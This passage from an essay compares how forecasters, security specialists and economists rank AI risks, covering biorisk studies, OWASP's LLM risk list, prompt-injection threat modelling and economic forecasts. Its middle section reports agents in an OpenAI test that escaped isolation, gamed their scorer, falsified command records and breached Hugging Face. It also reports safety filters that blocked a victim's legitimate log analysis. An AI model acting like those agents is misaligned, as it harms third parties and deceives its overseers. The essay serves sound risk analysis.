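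AI may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a considerable benefit, but they are evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn beginners into specialists.

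AI helped beginners far more with work on a computer. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two studies together suggest that beginners' success on written problems overstates their ability to do hands-on work.

The laboratory trial covers only one threat model, the untrained individual. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials, so a real attempt would be harder. But trained biologists might benefit more from the AI models than beginners did, and the models tested are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case.

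### Forecasts of an outbreak

Estimating the probability of a disaster from these findings requires judgment. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the practical virology test. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but the institute then found that OpenAI's o3 model already had.

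When Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question about 2028 to another panel in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median forecast was again 0.3%, rather than the roughly 1.5% one might have expected. The comparison is rough, since the panels had different members and the second also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Still, a model passing the test seems to have alarmed forecasters less once it had happened. The 0.3% also includes accidents such as laboratory leaks, so the panel's estimate for attacks alone would be lower.

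Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers only attacks by individuals or very small groups and estimates a 0.15% annual chance that one causes an epidemic, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. The model multiplies the number of people with the necessary skills by the share who would try in a given year and by the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic. The estimate rises to 1.0% if AI gives many more science graduates the skills and also helps them plan, and nobody adds safeguards. Righetti values the 12,000 additional expected deaths a year at about $100 billion. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimate, and their median rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

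These epidemics would typically kill 2.5 million people rather than 10 million, which raises the threshold for outranking harm A from 0.002% to 0.008%. Even the bottom of Righetti's range is above that. Anyone who trusts the forecasts to within a factor of ten should rank the epidemic first.

There are reasons not to trust them that far. The median member of Parry and colleagues' panel expected 27% of the AI group in the laboratory trial to finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists expected 40% and superforecasters 16%, but the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance. So forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test, then overestimated how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. Older forecasts are no more reassuring. In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, experts saw a 50% chance of a chemical, biological,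 radiological or nuclear terrorist attack within five years, a forecast that gets the same Brier score, 0.25, whether or not an attack happens.

### If p is uncertain by a factor of 1,000

The middle half of the second panel gave answers from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, and the full range was wider still. Suppose, then, that an expert can narrow p down only to within a factor of 1,000 and considers four values equally likely:

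| Probability of B each year | Expected cost of B | Worse than A, at $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001% | $10 million | No |
| 0.0001% | $100 million | No |
| 0.001% | $1 billion | No |
| 0.01% | $10 billion | Yes |
| Average: 0.0028% | $2.8 billion | Yes |

A is worse in three of the four cases, but B is worse on average, and the highest value accounts for 90% of B's average. If the expert gave the highest value less than about a 17% chance of being right, instead of 25%, and considered the other three equally likely, A would rank first. Two people could read the same studies, differ slightly about how likely the most alarming estimate is to be right, and rank A and B in opposite order.

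In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a paper about losing control of advanced AI, Bates argues that averages are misleading when estimates span several orders of magnitude, and prefers to show the whole range. The range more accurately describes what an expert knows. But it doesn't determine how a government should divide its budget, and the average is still the right number for someone who wants to minimise expected deaths.

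Another way to avoid the problem is to leave out harms with no observed cases. An AI-assisted biological attack then drops off the list, however many people it might kill. The rule prevents a budget from being spent on an endless supply of imagined disasters, but it treats the probability of an attack as zero, which 50 years of history cannot justify.

A rule for which risks stay on the list must also define a case. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) mentions five cases, made public by Anthropic, in which users concealed their country and sought Claude's help to make pathogens or toxins more dangerous. Anthropic does not offer Claude everywhere, so hiding a country does not prove that a user meant to kill anyone. The risk would stay on the list if the rule counted suspicious requests, but not if it counted victims.

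### Acting before the first attack

The main argument for acting early is that the first clear case could be the catastrophe itself. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wants several layers of defence in place before AI's ability to help make biological weapons is undeniable, or before someone has used it effectively. Righetti adds in the METR post that safeguards take months to develop, so companies that wait for a trial to show they need them will be late.

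The 2025 panel thought safeguards could substantially reduce the risk of an epidemic. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert would put that risk at 1.25% a year. Preventing jailbreaks and requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders would bring that estimate down to 0.4%. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the reduction would save an expected 850 lives a year, worth $8.5 billion at $10 million each. Safeguards also have drawbacks, such as filters that block legitimate scientific questions, but on these figures even expensive safeguards could be worthwhile.

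That calculation depends on the panel's numbers, and the best-known objection is that such numbers are unreliable. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. But they reply that governments must set priorities and do not, for example, worry much about alien invasions. They argue that a probability deserves trust if it rests on a record of similar events or on a well-tested theory. Forecasts of extinction from AI have neither, so in their view the numbers make speculation look like measurement. They also argue that a government owes the public defensible reasons for imposing costly rules, and that a forecaster's hunch is a poor reason.

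Defenders of forecasting answer, much as AI Impacts did about its surveys, that every decision depends on a guess. A government that spends its money on harm A is in effect assuming that p is below 0.002%, and stating the number at least lets others challenge it. They add that unreliable forecasts don't justify confidence that a risk is small, either.

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the second point, because they favour policies that help across a wide range of risks and would be useful even if the risk from AI turned out to be negligible. Better disease surveillance, for example, would also catch natural outbreaks. This approach could settle much of the practical dispute, but not whether to restrict the release of powerful models that anyone can download and modify. Such a restriction has serious drawbacks and is hard to justify unless the risk is substantial.

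Their objection is also weaker for biological attacks than for extinction, because researchers can learn from past attacks and epidemics and can test some of the steps in an attack separately. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which Kapoor co-wrote, described the existing studies as "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in method and transparency. The randomized trial has since addressed part of that criticism.

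### Disagreement within fields

None of these forecasting studies reports results for AI ethics researchers or economists, so we can't tell from them whether ethics researchers ask for actual victims and economists calculate expected costs, as one might expect. The fields they do report separately differ less than expected. In the 2025 study, experts and superforecasters gave similar estimates of how AI would change the risk. Virologists seem to have had higher expectations of the beginners than superforecasters had, but both groups were forecasting laboratory skills, not the risk of an epidemic.

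Other positions cut across fields. Kapoor and Stephen Casper, who works on AI safety, both co-wrote the sceptical 2024 review. Righetti calculated that AI could raise the risk of an attack several times over, then helped run the trial that found no significant benefit to beginners. Scientists are also divided. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), from MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that quite a few consider existing safeguards sufficient.

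The second panel's forecasts spanned a 200-fold range, even though everyone was forecasting the same year and the question fixed how many deaths or how much damage would count. The members therefore seem to have disagreed mostly about what the evidence implies. When they learned the trial's results and saw one another's forecasts, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, but the range of answers narrowed considerably. Evidence that everyone accepted may have brought them closer together, although some may just have moved towards the group.

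## How security specialists rank AI risks

Security specialists usually start from an attacker, a method called threat modelling. For most dangers, they ask how many people would attempt an attack and how many could succeed. Estimates of the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic, for example, depend heavily on both numbers. Threat modelling can rank a cheap and common attack above a far more destructive one, and it tends to miss harms that involve no attacker.

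### The attacker's view of an email assistant

A threat model for an AI assistant that reads a user's email and can send replies begins with what is worth protecting. This includes the contents of the mailbox, the power to write in the user's name, and access to other accounts, since many websites send password resets by email. The next step is to identify the possible attackers and their aims. A fraudster wants money from anyone, while a spy agency or a jealous former partner wants a particular person's mail.

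The specialist then works out how each attacker could get in, and what resources it would take to attempt the attack and to stop it. One route that needs few resources is prompt injection, in which text that a language model reads changes its behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Anyone who knows the user's address can send the assistant something to read, whereas breaking into the company that runs it takes time and skilled people.

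The last step is to rank the attacks by what a real attacker would probably do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fraudster can send malicious emails to a million users for $5,000 and steals $500 from each of the 100 whose assistants obey, for a profit of $45,000. Breaking into the company costs $2 million, has a 5% chance of success and would bring in $20 million, so the average attempt would lose $1 million. A successful break-in would do $500 million of damage, but criminals who compare the expected profits will choose email.

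Two security specialists could agree on every technical detail and still rank AI risks differently because one of them expects more spies. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) builds its scenarios from four quantities: the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm if they succeed. If 20 groups of fraudsters each run ten email campaigns a year, and steal $10 million a year in total, email fraud ranks above a spy agency's break-in attempt every five years that adds an expected $5 million of damage a year. With three such agencies, the expected damage from break-ins rises to $15 million a year, and break-ins rank first.

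### How OWASP compiles its rankings

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation, publishes a well-known list of the ten most critical risks in applications built on large language models. It is meant for the people who build and protect those applications. The 2025 edition ranked the risks by criticality, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* reported, and relied on the judgment of practitioners. A new edition replaced it in August 2026:

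| 2026 | Risk | Meaning | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals private data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model can do more than its task requires | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Outside components are unsafe | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the training data or the model | 4 |
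| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or blocks the service | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | People or software act on false output | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Users can extract instructions and other material meant to stay hidden | 7 (narrower) |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The databases that supply the model with relevant text have flaws | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it | 5 |

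For the new edition, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and found that 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide to the list by the security company Invicti. Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about and the incidents show what has caused harm.

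Practitioners' rankings and incident records differ most on prompt injection. Practitioners put it first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reported that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop it, so few successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if the danger were exaggerated. Comparing well-defended applications with poorly defended ones could help show which explanation is right.

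The published weights do not fully explain the order either. With these weights, prompt injection, which is first by vote and eleventh by incidents, has an average position of 3.5. Invicti reports that sensitive information disclosure ranks the same by vote and by incidents, so it would average 2 and finish ahead of prompt injection. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than the two sets of positions, such as scores, or also used its own judgment.

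The pattern is reversed for misinformation, which practitioners voted near the bottom but which ranks near the top based on incidents. A wrong answer in a chat window may only mislead the reader, but when a model controls other software, the same mistake can delete a file or open a false emergency report. Some practitioners may have ranked misinformation low because they were still thinking of chat windows.

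In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a separate list for models that act more independently. Its first entry is "agent goal hijack", in which malicious content changes an AI agent's objectives. In some of its examples, hidden instructions turned workplace assistants into tools for stealing data.

### Harms that have no attacker

Neither list has an entry for biased decisions or job loss. Infosecurity Magazine mentions bias only as a possible result of prompt injection, and biased data only as one cause of misinformation. A language model that selected benefit claimants the way the Dutch tax authority's software did could keep its data private, resist intruders and do what officials built it to do, and so avoid all ten problems in the table.

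The lack of an attacker only partly explains why the lists omit bias and job loss, because they include misinformation and excessive agency, which don't need an attacker either. The lists cover faults that developers can fix in their own applications, and people can lose their jobs to software that has no faults. The incident data could not have exposed the omission, since hardly anyone would report an unfair loan refusal to a database of software vulnerabilities. The omission is therefore poor evidence that security specialists consider bias unimportant. It does support the explanation that fields define harm differently, because in security a harm has to involve the failure of a system that someone is responsible for protecting.

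Money could also influence what counts as a security risk. In September, OWASP (2026) announced new sponsors for its AI project, including companies that sell AI security products. These companies benefit when a list of risks includes problems their products can reduce, but that doesn't show that sponsors affected the ranking.

Alignment researchers study a source of harm that traditional threat models leave out, the AI system itself. In response to this difference, Qi and colleagues proposed in 2024 that safety and security be managed together. Roughly, safety work tries to prevent unintended harm, and security work tries to prevent harm that an adversary causes on purpose. If the email assistant reveals a password, that is a security failure if a fraudster tricked it and a safety failure if it misunderstood its owner, though the owner may lose the same amount of money either way.

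The two fields also tend to favour different solutions. The 2026 OWASP list advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to limit what a fooled model can damage. Alignment researchers try to improve the model's behaviour, partly because they expect very capable models to find ways around such limits. The division between the fields has become less clear since OWASP began to treat models as actors as well as components. Its list for agents includes "rogue agents", a concern that alignment researchers share.

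### Putting a price on cybercrime

OWASP's lists rank risks without measuring their size, so they don't show whether the first risk is slightly or vastly worse than the second. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the research organisation GovAI, offers a partial measure. It treats the cost AI adds as the current yearly cost of cybercrime multiplied by the percentage increase due to AI, but it estimates only the current cost.

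They reviewed 27 existing estimates, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars, and noted that security companies may inflate their figures for publicity. Their own estimate combines a British government survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and worldwide spending on security. Individuals lose about $200 billion a year, businesses lose or spend another $200 billion because of attacks, and prevention costs $100 billion more. The total is about $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

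On the central estimate, AI would need to increase cybercrime by 20% to add $100 billion a year in damage, the level at which some AI companies would consider extra safeguards. But the baseline is so uncertain that the required increase could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. Lukosiute and colleagues also think the data are too incomplete to detect gradual increases caused by AI, so the damage could pass a company's threshold without anyone being able to show it.

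The estimate also changes which attacks seem most important. WannaCry, the 2017 worm, cost at most about $10 billion, or 2% of the yearly baseline. Many small frauds together therefore cost far more than a famous attack, but company safety frameworks usually focus on single events. The largest conceivable events are much worse than anything on record. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a study by Matthew van der Merwe in which an attack on the American power grid would have to leave around 100 million people without electricity for roughly a week to count as catastrophic. That is about 10,000 times the disruption of any cyberattack on a grid so far.

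The $500 billion excludes stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations, and deaths or illness when an attack disrupts a hospital. LEAP's cybercrime forecasts are narrower still, because they cover only losses that Americans report. Someone who ranks threats by these figures alone will tend to put fraud above espionage, partly because fraud is easier to count.

### The breach of Hugging Face

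In July 2026, an AI system acting without human direction attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that "an autonomous AI agent system" had broken into the company's internal systems that month, but the company did not know who was behind the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried it out.

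According to OpenAI's technical report, it was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do and tried to isolate them from the internet. The agents, separate copies of the models working with software tools, used an internal store of software packages to exchange messages. On 9 July, one agent reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the store. The next day, an agent found the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents.

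Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator access to some systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models or datasets on its site. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the breach the next day.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour using about 1,300 transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents used the message board from 7 to 13 July, and 700 joined the attack. The research model carried out most of the attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

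The two accounts differ about the motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents had worked out a general method of cheating within four hours, but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained that way. They most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. On METR and Redwood's account, the agents therefore still had a reason to attack after getting the answers. This motive also explains why more than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately falsified records of commands, although the falsified records the investigators saw were obvious tests and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

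The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach, or what the agents did before and after that week. OpenAI's own report describes agents leaving one another messages during training as early as May.

### Whether a model can be the adversary

Hugging Face could respond without knowing who the attacker was. It closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to the police. From the company's perspective, the attacker had an aim, the means to pursue it and several ways in, which is all a threat model requires.

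Security specialists disagree about how much this changes. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written in late July, stresses that there was "no external adversary" and that the techniques were familiar. It mostly gives traditional advice, such as isolating any system that runs a model's code and using credentials that expire quickly. OpenAI goes further and urges organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction.

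Some of the usual reasoning about attackers does not apply well to AI models. A criminal chooses targets that offer money or valuable data, whereas these agents chose Hugging Face because it might hold material related to their test, so a company that had listed every plausible criminal could still have missed this attack. It is also unclear whether fear of prison would deter a model, or whom the police should investigate. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told reporters he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

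OpenAI may have had a similar blind spot. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to agents that were using the package store as a message board and a way into the network. The staff advised that the test did not have to stop. The same behaviour from an outside intruder would probably have caused more alarm.

A model also differs from other adversaries because its developer can change what it tries to do. OpenAI's alignment lessons concern the training that led to the attack. One agent had exploited a flaw to copy a hidden reference answer, and the reward it received reinforced this behaviour. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment became more common as training went on. The test made matters worse because 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI later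 found that running its models with the instructions and software it uses for the public version of ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

An alignment researcher can read this as evidence that the models' behaviour was the main problem and that developers can improve it. A security specialist would ask about the remaining attacks. If a hundredfold reduction applied directly to the 700 agents that joined in, seven would still attack, and in July hundreds of agents were using one agent's method within hours. That is a strong argument for barriers that work even when a model misbehaves. But the agents got past OpenAI's existing barriers through flaws that nobody knew about, so there is also a strong case for working on the models. OpenAI plans to work on both the barriers and the models.

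Measures that make models safer can also weaken security. Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The filters are meant to stop criminals from getting help, but they could not distinguish criminals from victims. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers.

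SANS Internet Storm Center had advised treating OpenAI's account as marketing until someone corroborated it, because it also advertised the models' capabilities. Hugging Face's logs and the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined now support the account of the main events, so security specialists and alignment researchers can work from largely the same facts but still rank the danger differently. Even if the breach cost $50 million, that would be 0.01% of GovAI's estimate of yearly cybercrime losses. A specialist who ranks threats by past damage would therefore have little reason to move rogue models up the list. An alignment researcher would care more about how a stronger model might behave in the same situation.

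## How economists rank the risks of advanced AI

Economists usually worry about AI's effects on jobs, wages and the power of large companies. A few have also estimated the monetary cost of human extinction and concluded that society should spend heavily to prevent it.

### Data, work and democracy

Daron Acemoglu's essay *Harms of AI* (2021) is a good guide to the more common worries. It covers three areas:

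- **Data.** Companies with a lot of personal data can manipulate customers, charge them more and keep competitors out. People also give their data away too cheaply, because one person's data reveals a good deal about friends and similar strangers, who then have less privacy left to protect.
- **Work.** Firms automate too much, which pushes down wages and increases inequality without raising productivity much.
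- **Democracy.** Social media can polarise voters, and governments can use AI to watch their citizens.

None of these harms requires a machine smarter than people. Acemoglu blamed them on how companies and governments were using AI, and accepted that there was no conclusive evidence yet that the harms would be large.

A firm can profit from automating more than is good for society. Suppose a machine does a job for $45,000 a year, while the worker who does it now earns $50,000 and could produce only $40,000 of value elsewhere. The firm saves $5,000 by buying the machine, but society uses $45,000 of resources to free up labour worth $40,000. A tax system that favours machines over wages makes this kind of over-automation more common.

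Other economists are less sure. In May 2026, the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked a panel of American economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries within ten years. Fewer than 10% agreed, a quarter disagreed and almost two-thirds were uncertain, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026). They worried more about pay, with over half expecting AI to hurt the earning potential of many high-skilled workers.

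Economists also disagree about inequality and market power. In an earlier Clark Center poll, Acemoglu expected less educated workers to bear most of the burden, while David Autor, a labour economist also at MIT, thought AI was slightly more likely to reduce income inequality. On market power, Acemoglu told the Clark Center that AI could leave digital markets with even fewer dominant firms. William Nordhaus of Yale answered that entry was cheap and newcomers could threaten established companies.

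### Forecasts for 2050

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) compared the forecasts of 69 economists with those of 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, all surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants considered much the same slow and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030 as LEAP's experts, and a moderate scenario in which AI can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days.

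The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance and the average AI expert 62%. Economists gave rapid progress alone 14%. The groups' median forecasts for the American economy in 2050 were also fairly close:

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
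| Adults working or looking for work | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% | 60% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Wealth owned by the richest 10% of households | 75% | 75% | 74.5% | 75% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

For comparison, growth was about 2.4% a year before the survey, 62.6% of adults were in the labour force in early 2025, and the richest tenth owned 71.2% of wealth in 2023. Even assuming rapid progress, the economists forecast nothing unprecedented. The richest tenth last owned 80% of American wealth in 1939.

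An ageing population would shrink the labour force even without AI, so the team compared scenarios to estimate AI's share of the decline. Economists expected labour force participation in 2050 to be 59.2% if AI progress is slow and 55.0% if it is rapid. The difference of 4.2 percentage points equals about 11 million people at today's adult population, which the team rounds to 10 million lost jobs.

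Economists and AI experts disagree most about growth if AI progress is rapid. AI experts expected the economy to grow 5.3% a year, which would double it in about 13 years, while economists expected 3.5%, which would take 20. But AI experts were more pessimistic about workers. In the same scenario, they expected 8% unemployment in 2050, compared with the economists' 6%, and a slightly lower income for the typical household. They also expected workers to receive 40% of economic output, compared with the economists' 45% and about 55% today.

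The sample is small and may not be typical. The team invited 4,866 experts, of whom 147 finished the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from its list of well-known names. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, but correcting for experience and region made little difference to the results.

### What economists disagree about

Two economists can forecast different growth rates because one expects better AI, or because they expect the same AI to affect the economy differently. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, had argued that most disagreement was about how good AI would be. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the variance in economists' forecasts, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread.

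They used the growth rates that each economist considered low, central and high to estimate a full range of outcomes, both overall and for rapid progress. From these they worked out what the economist must expect if progress is slow or moderate. They then pooled everyone's ranges and split the total variance into four parts:

| Source of the variance | Growth, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
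|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome, given the pace of AI | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome, given the pace of AI | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the pace | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the pace | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Individual economists' uncertainty was the largest part. Their disagreements with one another were overwhelmingly about how AI of a given ability would affect the economy. This is evidence against the idea that economists would agree about growth and jobs if they agreed on how fast AI will improve.

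The result depends partly on how little the economists expected rapid AI progress to change growth. They gave it a 14% chance and thought it would add about one percentage point to growth in 2030. The variance between scenarios is therefore 0.14 × 0.86 × 1² = 0.12, or about 5% of the total of 2.2. If they had expected rapid progress to add ten points, the variance between scenarios would be 12, and the pace of AI would account for most of the total. Few people who expect explosive growth seem to have taken part, so Cunningham could still be right about a debate that includes them.

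The method also treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario, so it counts disagreement about which is more likely as disagreement about economics. This probably matters little for growth in 2030, because the median forecasts for the two were only 0.6 points apart. Karger and colleagues also warn that two people may imagine different AI abilities when they read the same scenario. In the written explanations, most of those who departed from the description assumed better software and slower robots.

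Forecasts from the LEAP panel offer some outside support for the finding. In February 2026, its members considered rapid progress more likely than this study's participants did, but made much the same economic forecasts.

### Why expect so little change?

The economists' most common reason was slow adoption. People took decades to make full use of electricity, engines and personal computers. Anton Korinek, an economist on leave at Anthropic, replied in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that AI may give societies only a few years to adapt. Software spreads faster than power stations, but a hospital adopting AI still has to change its procedures and decide who is liable for the machine's mistakes.

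Another reason is bottlenecks. If AI makes 80% of the work on a project instantaneous but the rest takes as long as before, the whole project is only five times faster. Economists mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centres, as well as jobs that still need people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those who forecast high growth answered that AI would speed up science and so find ways around many of these limits. Some economic models support this argument, because growth in them keeps accelerating once AI can automate both production and research.

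Some economists also pointed out that no rich country has ever sustained growth above 10%. This is a sensible starting point, but there has also never been a technology that could replace most researchers. The survey displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues accept that this may have kept forecasts too close to old trends.

Data on jobs are not yet conclusive. In August 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement, but found that the employment gap for young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI had widened to 19%. A Danish study that Karger and colleagues cite found a similar decline among young workers, but did not find that it was strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI.

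### When a modest forecast comes with an urgent priority

In July 2026, four months after the study appeared, 16 Nobel laureates and many other economists signed a statement that leaders "must act now" to prepare for AI that may become radically more powerful within ten years. The only risk it names is large-scale job displacement. According to Axios' *Top economists' AI warning* (2026), nearly 2,000 people, including computer scientists and technology executives, had signed it within days.

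People could sign the statement without forecasting mass unemployment, because it expresses a priority. Acemoglu is the clearest example. In 2024 he estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, among the lowest estimates by a prominent economist. Yet he signed, and wrote that steering AI "must be a first priority". These positions are consistent if, as he believes, companies are focusing on replacing workers when they could be helping them.

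John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". In his view, nobody should have steered the steam engine, and those who steered nuclear power destroyed it. His argument is about whether governments can reduce the harm, so someone who expects severe job losses could still accept it.

The 2026 study found a similar gap between economists' forecasts and the policies they supported. Economists expected a federal job guarantee to raise labour force participation more than any of the five other policies they considered, but only 13.7% supported it. Among the public, whose economic forecasts were not very different, 57.1% supported it. Economists preferred retraining workers, which 71.8% supported.

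None of these surveys asked economists to rank job losses against extinction, but some participants in the study mentioned existential risk in their explanations as one of several things that could reduce economic growth.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) weighs the risk of extinction against higher living standards. In his simplest model, society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year it runs, everyone's consumption grows at a rate *g*, and there is a probability *δ* that it kills everyone. If humanity survives, people keep their higher living standard.

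The answer depends on how much people value extra consumption compared with staying alive. Jones uses a standard utility function, a formula that turns consumption *c* into wellbeing:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

The number γ measures risk aversion and is the same kind of exponent as in the distributive weights used for the Dutch scandal. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes half as valuable to them if γ is 1 and a quarter as valuable if γ is 2, so people with a high γ have little reason to gamble their lives on becoming much richer. The constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive than dead, and Jones chooses it to fit the sums Americans already accept. If a life with 40 years left is worth about $10 million, each year is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000.

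Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the expected loss of life is smaller than the gain in consumption:

δ × (value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption) ≤ g

As people get richer, the ratio in brackets rises above six, and eventually they should stop. Jones's main example assumes 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, so they should stop when the ratio reaches ten:

| γ | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
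|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With γ at 1, the ratio rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so people must become 55 times as rich before it reaches ten. With γ at 2, it rises linearly with consumption and reaches ten after a 57% increase in consumption. If the yearly risk is 2%, the limit is five. The ratio is already six, so society should never switch the AI on at either value of γ.

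In a second version, the whole risk comes at once and growth then continues forever. With γ at 2, society should accept a risk of at most 4.9% in return for 10% growth. Even infinite consumption would raise the limit only to 7.1%, because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is above 1. If AI delivers 10% growth and also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 29%, because longer lives directly offset the chance of an early death.

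The 10% growth rate is far higher than the survey participants expected. If AI produced all of the 3.5% growth that the economists expected under rapid progress, the simple model would give a maximum acceptable risk of 3.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.6% a year. An economist who doubts that AI will produce great wealth should therefore be less willing to risk extinction for it. Many such economists also doubt the danger, and Jones thinks the AI most likely to bring enormous gains is also the most dangerous.

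### How discounting changes the ranking

Economists usually give future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. At a yearly discount rate *r*, a harm *t* years away counts for 1 ÷ (1 + r)^t of the same harm today:

| Discount rate | Harm in 10 years | Harm in 50 years | Harm in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 61% | 37% |
| 3% | 74% | 23% | 5% |
| 7% | 51% | 3% | 0.1% |

Suppose one policy would prevent 1,000 deaths ten years from now and another would prevent 5,000 deaths a century from now. At an annual discount rate of 1%, the first is worth as much as preventing 905 deaths today and the second 1,849, so the second is better. At 3%, the values fall to 744 and 260, and the first is better. The ranking changes at a rate of about 1.8%.

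There are two main reasons to discount. One is that people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. The other is impatience, a preference for having good things sooner. A common formula adds them together:

discount rate = impatience + γ × growth rate

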